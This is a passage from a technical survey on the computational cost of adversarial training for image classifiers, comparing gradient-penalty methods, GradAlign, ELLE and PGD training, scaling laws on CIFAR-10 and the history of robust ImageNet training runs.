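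They then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with four consumer GPUs. The errors below are top-5 errors, which count a mistake only if the right class is missing from the network's five best guesses:

| Training | Time (hours) | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.3 | 6.9% | 90.2% | 98.9% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 32.6 | 7.7% | 70.6% | 97.5% |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 33.9 | 10.3% | 52.8% | 95.9% |

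The extra time is modest, 61% to 67%. By the count it should have been 133%, so work unrelated to the network's arithmetic, such as loading photographs, probably took up much of all three runs. The protection is also limited. Even with five guesses, the better network failed on more than half the images at 2/255, and at 8/255 it was hardly better than no defence. This may be partly because these ImageNet networks used the l2 penalty, while the table shows l-infinity attacks. Against l2 attacks, the average change needed to fool the network rose from 0.55 to 1.75. Finlay and Oberman had nothing to compare these figures with, because adversarial training on ImageNet was too slow for them to run.

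*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) removes even the one remaining input gradient. Its penalty uses a small fixed set of directions, recomputed at each training step without differentiating with respect to the input. In the reported experiments, the images had 784 values, the size of an MNIST digit, and removing seven directions from an attack removed about two thirds of its effect. Training took as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps, but multi-step adversarial training remained substantially better at large budgets. It is an open question whether a handful of directions would be enough for ImageNet images, which have 192 times as many values.

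### Penalising departures from a straight line

Another option is to leave the gradient's size alone, or nearly so, and penalise the error of the straight-line approximation. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define this error at its worst point within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)\big|$$

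No allowed change can alter the loss by more than |δ·∇ₓL| + γ, so a network for which both terms are small is safe. Their method, local linearity regularisation, therefore trains on

$$L(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,\big|\delta_{*}^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)\big|$$

where δ* is the point that maximises γ. Finding δ* takes a gradient search like PGD's, and the formula contains an input gradient, so the weight update needs double backpropagation as well. The method has both kinds of extra cost. Its appeal is that a short search is enough. Qin and colleagues observed that CIFAR-10 networks trained with only one or two PGD steps had a very bent loss, with γ around 10, while four or more steps brought γ down to about 0.1. Penalising γ directly straightens the loss without the additional steps.

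They report a fivefold speed-up over adversarial training on ImageNet, using 128 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes the cost of the same method as comparable to that of PGD training. Both can be right, depending on how many steps each method uses. By the count used here, the method costs 2K + 9 with K search steps. Two steps would cost 13, the same as five-step PGD training, and a fivefold saving would need a PGD baseline with about 31 steps. Against the ten-step training common on CIFAR-10, the saving would be a factor of 1.8.

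The robustness results were strong for 2019. A ResNet-152 trained this way classified 47% of ImageNet test images correctly under attack at 4/255, although limited compute meant that Qin and colleagues attacked only the first 1,000 images. On CIFAR-10 they compared a weak attack with a very strong one that tries every wrong class in turn. The adversarially trained WideResNet's accuracy fell from 56.8% under the weak attack to 48.8% under the strong one, while theirs fell from 54.2% to 51.1%, so the weak attack alone would have ranked the two methods in the wrong order. Under the strong attack, the original CURE network had 37.6% accuracy, and a version that Qin and colleagues retrained had 45.4%.

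Andriushchenko and Flammarion use linearity for a narrower purpose, which is to repair single-step training. FGSM finds the best attack within the budget if the input gradient is the same everywhere in it. When the gradient varies too much, single-step training can suddenly lose its robustness, the failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Their penalty, GradAlign, compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at a random nearby point x + η:

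$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *SORA* (2026), which compares several single-step methods, adds the penalty to the loss on attacked images with a weight of 0.2, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion recommend. The penalty requires no search for a worst point, but training has to differentiate through two gradients. Even if the program reuses one of them for the attack, the total is 15, three times that of plain single-step training.

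ELLE, by Rocamora and colleagues, has the same aim and avoids input gradients in the penalty altogether. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, restate it as the average of

$$\big|\alpha L(x+\eta_1)+(1-\alpha)L(x+\eta_2)-L(x+\alpha\eta_1+(1-\alpha)\eta_2)\big|^2$$

Here η₁ and η₂ are random changes within the budget, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The formula uses the loss at two points near the image and at a third point on the line between them. If the loss is linear along that line, its value at the third point is the weighted average of the other two. The formula needs only these three loss values, and an ordinary backward pass gives the weight update. The three forward passes and their backward passes add 9 to the 5 of single-step training, for a total of 14, almost the same as GradAlign.

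### GradAlign and PGD training change places

Pan and Yao timed both penalties in one codebase, on CIFAR-10 and on the larger images of Tiny-ImageNet. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs:

| Method | CIFAR-10: time (s) | Memory (GB) | Robust accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet: time (s) | Memory (GB) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step FGSM | 1,996 | 1.39 | 37.3% | 8,109 | 4.56 | 14.9% |
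| ELLE | 2,943 | 2.50 | 32.5% | 19,270 | 8.85 | 18.8% |
| GradAlign | 5,612 | 2.01 | 48.0% | 35,944 | 6.76 | 17.9% |
| PGD | 6,954 | 1.30 | 44.3% | 28,575 | 4.47 | 17.0% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 7,027 | 1.39 | 50.5% | 28,573 | 4.56 | 19.8% |

GradAlign was 19% faster than PGD training on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny-ImageNet it was 26% slower, and less robust than PGD training with weight averaging.

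Pan and Yao conclude that gradient alignment requires a prohibitive amount of computation at larger resolutions, but resolution alone doesn't explain why GradAlign went from faster than PGD training to slower. A larger image increases the arithmetic of every pass by about the same factor, so the ratios between methods should stay roughly constant. PGD training did take 3.5 times as long as single-step training on both datasets, but GradAlign went from 2.8 times as long to 4.4 times. Double backpropagation can't be the whole reason either, because ELLE doesn't use it and its ratio rose in about the same proportion, from 1.5 to 2.4.

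Idle hardware could explain this. A batch of small CIFAR-10 images may not keep a GPU busy, so the extra images that ELLE and GradAlign process can use the idle capacity and add little time. Larger images would leave no idle capacity. PGD's steps run one after another, so they can't use spare capacity at either image size. But the benchmark also switches from a ResNet-18 to a slightly different network for Tiny-ImageNet, so it can't separate the effect of image size from that of the network.

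The reversal also depends on the PGD baseline. Pan and Yao don't state how many steps they used, but a ratio of 3.5 corresponds to about seven steps by the 2K+3 count. With ten steps, PGD training would have taken around 38,700 seconds on Tiny-ImageNet, and GradAlign would still have been faster.

ELLE, which avoids second derivatives, needs almost as much arithmetic as GradAlign but took just over half the time on both datasets. This agrees with Finlay and Oberman's finding that ordinary passes run faster than double backpropagation even when they involve no less arithmetic. However, ELLE needed 80% to 94% more memory than single-step training, compared with 45% to 48% more for GradAlign, presumably because ELLE holds the intermediate results for three additional copies of each image.

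ELLE's low average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 reflects a collapse in at least one run. The standard deviation between runs was 25 points, which would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Under ten-step PGD, a weaker attack, the average was 50.7% and the standard deviation only 3.5 points, so that attack largely failed to reveal the collapse.

### Does double backpropagation scale to ImageNet?

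Finlay and Oberman justify their approximation by stating that double backpropagation doesn't currently scale to large networks. They compare speeds on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, but give no ImageNet timing for the exact method. The approximation's speed advantage grows from 10% to 50% in these comparisons, which suggests a trend but doesn't show that the exact method would fail on large networks.

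Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) used double backpropagation on ImageNet in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. They tested whether more robust networks also have clearer saliency maps, which are pictures of the pixels that most affect a network's answer. To get networks of varying robustness, they fine-tuned an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 for 35 epochs with the squared l2 penalty, at seven values of λ. They used two P100 GPUs and a total batch of only 32 images, possibly because of the memory demand. Still, each network processed about 45 million full-size images on hardware that a university group could afford. Double backpropagation was therefore already feasible at this scale in 2019, contrary to the claim that it doesn't scale.

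Etmann and colleagues measured robustness as the median change needed to fool a network, which rose with λ. That leaves open how the penalty compares with adversarial training at the standard budget. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues answered this five years later. They trained a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, for 100 epochs from a network with ordinary training, using the l1 norm of the input gradient as the penalty. The network never saw an attacked image. They timed each method on the same eight V100 GPUs and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack:

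| Training | Seconds per batch | Clean accuracy | Robust at 1/255 | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.749 | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 1.848 | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| PGD, 3 steps | 2.943 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

Training with the penalty took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training and 63% as long as three-step PGD training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues predict almost exactly this saving by counting 5 passes for the penalty and 8 for PGD, weighting forward and backward passes equally. The count used here gives 6 and 9, or 67%, so the predicted saving hardly depends on how passes are counted. The penalised network's robust accuracy was 4.5 points lower than the PGD network's at 4/255, and lower by about one point or less at the smaller budgets. Those smaller gaps may understate the penalty's disadvantage,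 since the PGD network was trained for 4/255 and one trained for a smaller budget might do better there. Raising the penalty's weight lifted robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

Three-step PGD uses more compute than the penalty, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better with equal compute. Single-step training, at 5 units of compute, is a closer match. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried it on the same network, it overfitted catastrophically. Just before the collapse, at epoch 43, it was 0.8 points less robust than the penalised network. Two-step PGD, at 7 units, would be a harder test.

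Small gradients can be a sign of gradient obfuscation, but two checks found no sign of it here. Doubling the number of iterations in most of AutoAttack's attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points. Attacks computed on the adversarially trained network and transferred to the penalised one left 63.6% of images correctly classified, compared with 54% for attacks computed directly on the penalised network. If the penalised network's gradients were obfuscated, the transferred attacks should have worked better than the direct ones.

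The penalty also reduced curvature without targeting it. The largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian averaged around a million in the ordinary network, 0.79 in the penalised network and 0.75 in the adversarially trained one. Moving away from the image along the direction of an attack, curvature rose faster in the penalised network than in the adversarially trained one, which fits the penalised network's larger deficit at larger budgets.

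Why did earlier gradient penalties do so badly on ImageNet? Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trace much of it to the activation function, the simple nonlinear step between layers. The usual choice, ReLU, passes positive values through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. GeLU, which Swin Transformers use, has a similar shape with a rounded corner. They took one ResNet-50, swapped the activation function, and trained each version both ways for 50 epochs:

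| Training | Activation function | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-norm penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| PGD, 3 steps | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| PGD, 3 steps | GeLU | 59.34% | 32.64% |

Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function added 23 points for the penalty and 1 point for PGD training. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces joined at sharp edges. Double backpropagation can compute how a weight change would tilt the piece that the image lies on, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the same change might push the image over an edge onto a steeper piece. A smooth function rounds the edges, so the slope changes gradually and the second derivatives capture the change. Qin and colleagues had replaced ReLU with softplus, another smooth function, for the same reason.

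Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note in their discussion of CURE that the Hessian of the class scores is exactly zero within one piece of a ReLU network, and that only a finite step reveals the bending that matters for an attack. A finite difference is less sensitive to this problem because its step can cross an edge between pieces and capture the change in slope. On a ReLU network, the approximation can therefore measure something that the exact derivative misses, in addition to taking less computation.

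## How does the cost grow with image size, dataset size and model size?

The compute for a whole training run is the product of four factors:

$$\text{total}=\text{passes per image}\times\text{FLOPs per pass}\times\text{images}\times\text{epochs}$$

The attack and the loss determine the number of passes, for example 23 for ten-step PGD training. Image size and model size determine the FLOPs of one forward pass. Since the factors multiply, doubling any one doubles the total.

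### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in an image, so its compute grows in proportion to the number of pixels. ImageNet-1k has 25.6 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and each image has 49 times as many pixels. With the same network, attack and number of epochs, training on ImageNet-1k therefore takes about 1,250 times as much compute.

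Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, report that 400 epochs of ten-step TRADES training on CIFAR-10 took a large WideResNet more than 16 days on four V100 GPUs. They called ImageNet impractical for their study. At 1,250 times the compute, the same four GPUs would need about 55 years.

But nobody moves a CIFAR-10 network to ImageNet unchanged. A WideResNet for CIFAR-10 runs its first group of layers at the full 32 by 32 positions. A ResNet-50 for ImageNet shrinks the image from 224 by 224 to 56 by 56 positions within its first two layers, so its main layers start with only about three times as many positions as the WideResNet's. They are also much narrower. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, give the counts for the CIFAR-10 networks below, and the ResNet-50 figure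 is the usual one:

| Network and dataset | Multiply-adds per forward pass (billions) | Compute per epoch, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 5.2 | 1 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 38.8 | 7.5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.1 | 20 |
| WideResNet-28-10 unchanged, ImageNet | 255 | 1,250 |

Debenedetti and colleagues' counts for WideResNets are twice as high, at 10.5 billion for the 28-10 and 77.6 billion for the 70-16, evidently because they count multiplications and additions separately.

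With these networks, an ImageNet epoch takes 20 times as much compute as a CIFAR-10 epoch, but only 2.7 times as much if the CIFAR-10 network is the WideResNet-70-16. Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs with three-step PGD would take about 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Training Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network took over 100 times as much.

Measured training times also grow by far less than a factor of 1,250. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) trained networks on both datasets with A100 GPUs and similar settings. Adversarial training took around two hours at most on CIFAR-10 and one to four days on ImageNet. If the number of GPUs was the same for both, ImageNet took roughly 12 to 48 times as long.

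Designers can keep the amount of computation nearly constant as images get larger. In *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity* (2020), a network designed for about 1,000 million FLOPs needed 1,019 million on 32-pixel images of house numbers. The version for 64-pixel Tiny-ImageNet images needed 1,056 million, only 4% more for four times as many pixels. The drawback is that the network discards fine detail early.

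### Higher resolution in convolutional networks and vision transformers

Doubling an image's height and width quadruples a convolutional network's arithmetic and the memory needed for its intermediate results. The memory needed for the weights stays the same.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each patch as a list of d numbers. With n patches, one layer of the standard design takes about

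$$12\,n\,d^2+2\,n^2 d$$

multiply-adds. The first term covers the multiplications by weights, which are the same for every patch. The second covers attention, the step in which the network compares every patch with every other patch. Doubling the side of the image quadruples n, which multiplies the first term by 4 and the second by 16. For the common "Base" size, where d is 768, this gives:

| Image side (pixels) | Patches | Share of arithmetic in attention | Transformer arithmetic, relative to 224 pixels | Convolutional network |
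|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 196 | 4% | 1 | 1 |
| 448 | 784 | 15% | 4.5 | 4 |
| 896 | 3,136 | 40% | 26 | 16 |

At ImageNet's usual resolution, the two kinds of network therefore scale almost alike, and the difference becomes serious only for much larger images. Some transformers, such as Swin and XCiT, avoid this difference because their arithmetic grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Swin compares patches only within small windows, and XCiT compares the d features with each other instead of comparing patches.

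The four factors aren't fully independent, because a larger network may need a stronger attack during training. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), the largest XCiT reached 43.78% robust accuracy on ImageNet after single-step training and 47.60% after two-step training. The second step adds 40% to the compute by the 2K+3 count. Researchers often compensate by cutting another factor. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), for example, trained on ImageNet for only 10 epochs to save time.

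### A scaling law for robustness on CIFAR-10

The product gives the compute of a training run but not the resulting robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that robustness by fitting a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of data. Their 238 training runs took more than 10²² FLOPs in total. The runs for the fits used eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights and synthetic images of seven quality levels.

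They measured image quality by FID, the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Lower is better, and 0 means that the statistics match perfectly. Their main formula is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of images that the network processes in training, and L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. E′ is a floor that neither can lower. The fit gave A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. The other two quantities depend on the images:

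$$B'=9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}\qquad\qquad E'=0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

Worse images raise the minimum loss and reduce how much of the loss more images can remove. The formula also accurately predicted the losses on two sets of synthetic images that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit.

Because these exponents are small, reducing either term takes a large increase in scale. Halving the model-size term takes 2^(1/0.24), or about 18, times as many weights. Halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.23), or about 20, times as many images. Compute is proportional to the number of weights times the number of images, so halving both terms takes about 370 times as much compute.

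For Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, with 366 million weights and 500 million training images, the model-size term is about 0.06, the data term 0.07 and the floor 0.56. The floor therefore makes up four fifths of the loss. They found that accuracy falls by about 0.75 points for each 0.01 increase in loss, so 370 times the compute would add only about 5 points.

They also found that a run takes close to 7,822 × N × D FLOPs. Ten-step TRADES training takes 27 forward passes per image, so each pass takes about 290 FLOPs per weight, or 145 multiply-adds. The number is this high because a convolutional network reuses each weight at many positions. The usual constant for language models is 6, since ordinary training takes 3 passes and each weight is used in one multiply-add, or 2 FLOPs, per token (a word or piece of a word). A ResNet-50 at ImageNet resolution uses about 160 multiply-adds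 per weight, so its constant would be only slightly higher than 7,822.

### Smaller networks and more images

A fixed compute budget can train a large network on few images or a small one on many. The formula's exponents are nearly equal, so the best split increases network size and the number of images at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, the network should have roughly three times as many weights and train on roughly three times as many images. Another of Bartoldson and colleagues' three fitting methods gave somewhat larger networks, but by all three, the previous best run wasn't compute-optimal.

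In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million weights for the equivalent of 2,000 CIFAR-10 epochs, or 100 million images. It reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues matched this with 20% fewer training FLOPs. When they used as many FLOPs as the earlier run, a network with only 79 million weights reached 71.59%. This smaller network was trained on more images, and it takes less than a third of the compute to run and to attack. Their best network, trained with more compute, reached 73.71%.

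Wang and colleagues' earlier results suggested the same. Their WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.35% after 400 epochs. Training a WideResNet-70-16 for the same number of epochs took 7.4 times as much compute and added 2.2 points. Training the smaller network for 2,400 epochs, with more synthetic images and a larger batch, took 6 times as much compute as the original run and added 4.0 points.

Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss. The smaller network is usually the better choice if it will be run many times or attacked thoroughly.

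### The plateau near 90%

With perfect synthetic images (an FID of 0) and unlimited compute, only the floor of 0.48 remains, which corresponds to about 90% accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to this level would take 10³⁰ FLOPs, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 or MI300 chips. That estimate extrapolates to nearly a billion times the compute of their best run, which took a little over 10²¹ FLOPs. With images from their best generator, at an FID of 1.65, the formula's ceiling is only about 84%, however much compute is used.

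The curve may level off below 100% partly because some attacked test images no longer fit their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. Assuming these people would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the researchers classed 727 of the images as invalid, meaning that the attack had made the original label a poor description of the picture. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for example because the attack had made a horse look like a dog.

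A budget of 8/255 is evidently large enough to change what some 32-pixel images show, although the standard budgets are meant to avoid this. Excluding the invalid images raises the best network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The close match between the human figure and the predicted plateau is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three people belonged to the research team and the plateau depends on an extrapolation to perfect data.

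### Does more compute buy less than in standard training?

Debenedetti and colleagues are more pessimistic about scaling. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, using over 10,000 GPU-hours, and varied the size of the network, the loss, the number of attack steps, the activation function, the number of epochs and whether to add a million synthetic images. They then divided the range of compute into 19 intervals, took the most robust network in each, and fitted

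$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\propto\;\text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

With this exponent, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would lift a network from 60% to 61.4%. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that extra compute brings smaller gains in adversarial training than in standard training.

The experiments show slow growth, but the comparison with standard training is less certain because the paper took the faster growth of standard training from earlier work and didn't measure it with the same networks. An exponent for accuracy is also hard to compare with one for error. A standard classifier that improves from 94% to 97% accuracy halves its errors, but its accuracy rises by a factor of only 1.03.

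Debenedetti and colleagues' choice of data probably also flattened the curve. They never used more than a million synthetic images, while Bartoldson and colleagues used up to 100 million for their fits. Some of the additional compute went into more attack steps or a loss that takes more compute, instead of more data. Debenedetti and colleagues saw much better scaling with synthetic images than without them. They also reached only 59.92% with a recipe whose published result was 63.58%, so some of their large runs may have fallen short of what the method can do.

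A later fit gives a steeper slope. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, plotted AutoAttack accuracy against training compute for earlier CIFAR-10 networks and drew a straight line through the points. Each tenfold increase in compute added 4.2 points. The table compares this line with Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, assuming the best split of compute and images with an FID of 1.65:

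| Training compute (FLOPs) | Bartoldson and colleagues' formula | Stalder and colleagues' line |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 65.8% | 65.0% |
| 10²⁰ | 70.0% | 69.2% |
| 10²¹ | 73.3% | 73.4% |
| 10²² | 75.7% | 77.6% |

The first three rows agree to within a percentage point, although the formula predicts accuracy under 40-step PGD, which is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, because Stalder and colleagues included Bartoldson and colleagues' networks in their fit. Beyond the data, the two curves diverge quickly. The straight line would reach 90% at about 10²⁵ FLOPs, a hundred thousand times less than 10³⁰. It would later exceed 100%, which is impossible, so a curve that bends is more plausible. But any estimate this far beyond the data depends largely on the choice of curve.

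These fits leave out network design, which can matter as much as a tenfold increase in compute. Huang and colleagues rearranged the layers inside a WideResNet-70-16 and raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 56.8% to 60.5%, with only 1% more FLOPs. They also found that deep, narrow networks are more robust than shallow, wide ones at equal FLOPs. Deep networks can run more slowly at equal FLOPs, but they still seem to be more robust at equal training time. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), a 46-layer network took about as long to train as a wider 28-layer one, and its robust accuracy was 0.7 to 1 point higher.

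### Synthetic images need compute too

The data term requires far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, so researchers have to generate more, usually with a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Wang and colleagues used one that takes about 20 steps per image. For their smallest set, they generated 5 million images and kept the 1 million that an ordinary classifier scored highest.

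Their training time per epoch leaves out the generator's computation. They define an epoch as 50,000 images whatever the size of the synthetic set, for example 15,000 real images and 35,000 synthetic ones. That is a fair way to compare training runs. Debenedetti and colleagues also left generation out of their FLOP counts, arguing that it is negligible next to training and that many runs can share the same images.

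Whether the compute for generating training images is negligible depends on how often each image is used. Suppose one generator step takes as much compute as one forward pass of the classifier. Generating 5 million images then takes 100 million passes, while 400 epochs of ten-step TRADES training take 540 million, so generation adds 19%. Bartoldson and colleagues' best run used 300 million different images. Under the same assumption, generating them took 6 billion passes and training took 13.5 billion, so generation added 44%. The true figure was probably lower because their classifier was very large, but it could be higher for a small classifier. Sharing images reduces the compute needed. Stalder and colleagues, for instance, trained on images that Wang and colleagues had published.

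Better images take more steps. Bartoldson and colleagues generated images with the same diffusion model at several settings, and their formula implies a ceiling on robust accuracy for each:

| Steps per image | FID | Implied ceiling on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.79 | 76% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 82% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 83% |
| Perfect images | 0 | 90% |

Increasing the number of steps from 7 to 10 raises the ceiling by 6 points, but going from 10 to 20 adds only 1.5. Closing the rest of the gap would require a better generator.

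Larger images take more compute to generate, and good generators for them are harder to train. Wang and colleagues tested synthetic training images on Tiny-ImageNet, where an earlier group's network had reached 21.56% robust accuracy without them. A million images from a generator trained only on Tiny-ImageNet raised this to 23.40%, while a generator trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%. Most of the gain therefore depended on a generator that had learned from a much larger set of real images, and training that generator also took compute.

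### Fits on larger images

Bartoldson and colleagues' formula has no term for image size, since every image in the study was 32 by 32 pixels. It also applies to only one family of networks, one perturbation budget and ten attack steps. They suggest using vision transformers on ImageNet to test whether model size and dataset size should still grow together.

The formula assumes that a network trains on nearly every image only once, while ImageNet training repeats the same 1.28 million images every epoch. *VanillaBench* (2026), which measures how much clean-image accuracy robust networks lose, covers 30 robust ImageNet networks, 29 of which used no additional training data. A network usually learns less from repeated images than from new ones, so extra epochs on ImageNet may improve robustness less than the CIFAR-10 exponent implies.

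No fit of the same kind seems to exist for adversarial training on ImageNet. The nearest is in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which compares image models ranging from a ResNet-50 to very large vision transformers. The average attack success rate fell by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of weights. But the attacks used were random changes, masks, image corruptions and changes of style. None searched for the most damaging change within a small limit, and ordinary networks can do well against attacks like the ones used while failing completely under PGD.

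*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) estimates how much compute adversarial training needs to bring the attack success rate on text classifiers below 10% at each model size. On a spam-detection task, the compute grew roughly as the 0.6th power of the number of weights. A model ten times as large needed about four times as much compute for its defence, while its original training had needed ten times as much. Larger models apparently needed fewer attacked examples, which partly offset the extra compute each example took. An equivalent study on ImageNet would have to train networks of several sizes to the same robust accuracy and compare the compute each one took.

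## What has it taken to train robust models on ImageNet?

By one consistent estimate, published ImageNet runs have taken between about 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The earliest, from 2016, gave almost no protection against multi-step attacks, and the largest, from 2024, reached 71% robust accuracy at 4/255. Compute per run hardly grew between 2018 and 2023, because researchers cut the number of attack steps and used the freed compute to train larger networks on more images.

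### From one attack step to thirty

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, brought adversarial training to ImageNet using Inception v3, a convolutional network from Google. They trained it on 50 machines. Each weight update used 32 images per machine, or 1,600 in total, half of them adversarially perturbed. Over about 150,000 updates, the network processed 240 million images, or 187 epochs.

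The attack took a single gradient step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. Kurakin and colleagues avoided using the true label because of an effect they called label leaking. A single step computed from the true label changes the image so predictably that the network can learn to recognise the change. The network then classifies attacked images better than clean ones, without being robust.

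At 16/255, the defended network classified 73.9% of images correctly under the single-step attack but only 1.5% under an iterative version, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks, but this took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. They suspected that they needed much larger networks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) improved resistance to attacks computed on other networks, and its Inception-ResNet v2 won the first round of a 2017 defence competition. An attacker with full access to the network could still defeat it almost completely.

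In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) were the first to train with PGD on ImageNet. They used 53 workers, including three spares, with one P100 GPU each. Training took about six days, or roughly 7,600 GPU-hours. Each weight update had to wait for gradients from 50 workers. When workers updated the weights independently, some gradients were computed from outdated weights and training converged poorly.

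Plain PGD training on a mixture of clean and attacked images reached only 3.9% accuracy under targeted attacks of up to 16/255. Adding a penalty for differences between the network's class scores on the clean and attacked versions of an image raised accuracy to 27.9%, but other researchers soon disputed that figure.

In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) got much better results with a larger attack. They trained on 128 V100 GPUs for 110 epochs, with 30 PGD steps per image and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Training took 38 hours for a ResNet-101 and 52 hours for a ResNet-152, or 4,864 and 6,656 GPU-hours. The ResNet-152 would have taken nine months to train on a single V100.

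The ResNet-152 classified 52.5% of images correctly under a 10-step attack and 39.2% under a 2,000-step attack. Adding four denoising blocks, which smooth the network's intermediate results by averaging similar features, raised these figures to 55.7% and 42.6%. The plain ResNet-152's accuracy on clean images was 62.3%, down from 78.9% with ordinary training, whereas Kurakin and colleagues' network had lost less than one percentage point.

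It isn't clear why plain PGD training worked so much better here than for Kannan and colleagues. Xie and colleagues used a different network and larger batches, and trained only on attacked images, but they didn't test these changes separately. Their accuracies would be lower in a modern comparison, because each of their attacks aimed at one randomly chosen class, which is harder for the attacker than aiming at whichever wrong class is closest, such as a similar breed of dog.

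### Fewer steps and a smaller budget

From 2020 onwards, most ImageNet runs used a perturbation budget of 4/255 and at most three attack steps. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 this way in 2020, for 100 epochs. By the 2K+3 count, training with three steps takes as much compute per image as 9 forward passes, and training with 30 steps takes as much as 63, so reducing the steps from 30 to three alone cuts training compute by a factor of seven.

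So few steps are enough partly because the budget is smaller. Xie and colleagues moved each colour value by 1/255 per step, so an attack that started from the original image needed at least 16 steps to reach the edge of their 16/255 budget. With a budget and a step size of 4/255, one step is enough. The loss is also closer to linear over a short distance, so the first gradient better predicts which changes will increase it.

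A smaller perturbation budget also raises the reported accuracy. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) tested one network, trained for 4/255, at several budgets. Its robust accuracy was 66.9% at 2/255, 56.1% at 4/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. A modern network's accuracy at 4/255 therefore doesn't by itself show that it is better than a network from 2018.

When Singh and colleagues trained a small network for 50 epochs, one attack step gave 46.4% and two gave 47.5%. In longer runs, a third step added 0.7 points for the small network and 0.14 for a large one, while increasing compute by 29%. They concluded that two steps were a good compromise. They didn't try ten, so the loss from stopping at three is unknown, although the gains were shrinking quickly. *Generalist++* (2025), which combines separately trained networks to balance clean and robust accuracy,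 also uses three steps instead of ten on ImageNet to save compute. Other groups used only one step, or reused each gradient for both the attack and the weight update.

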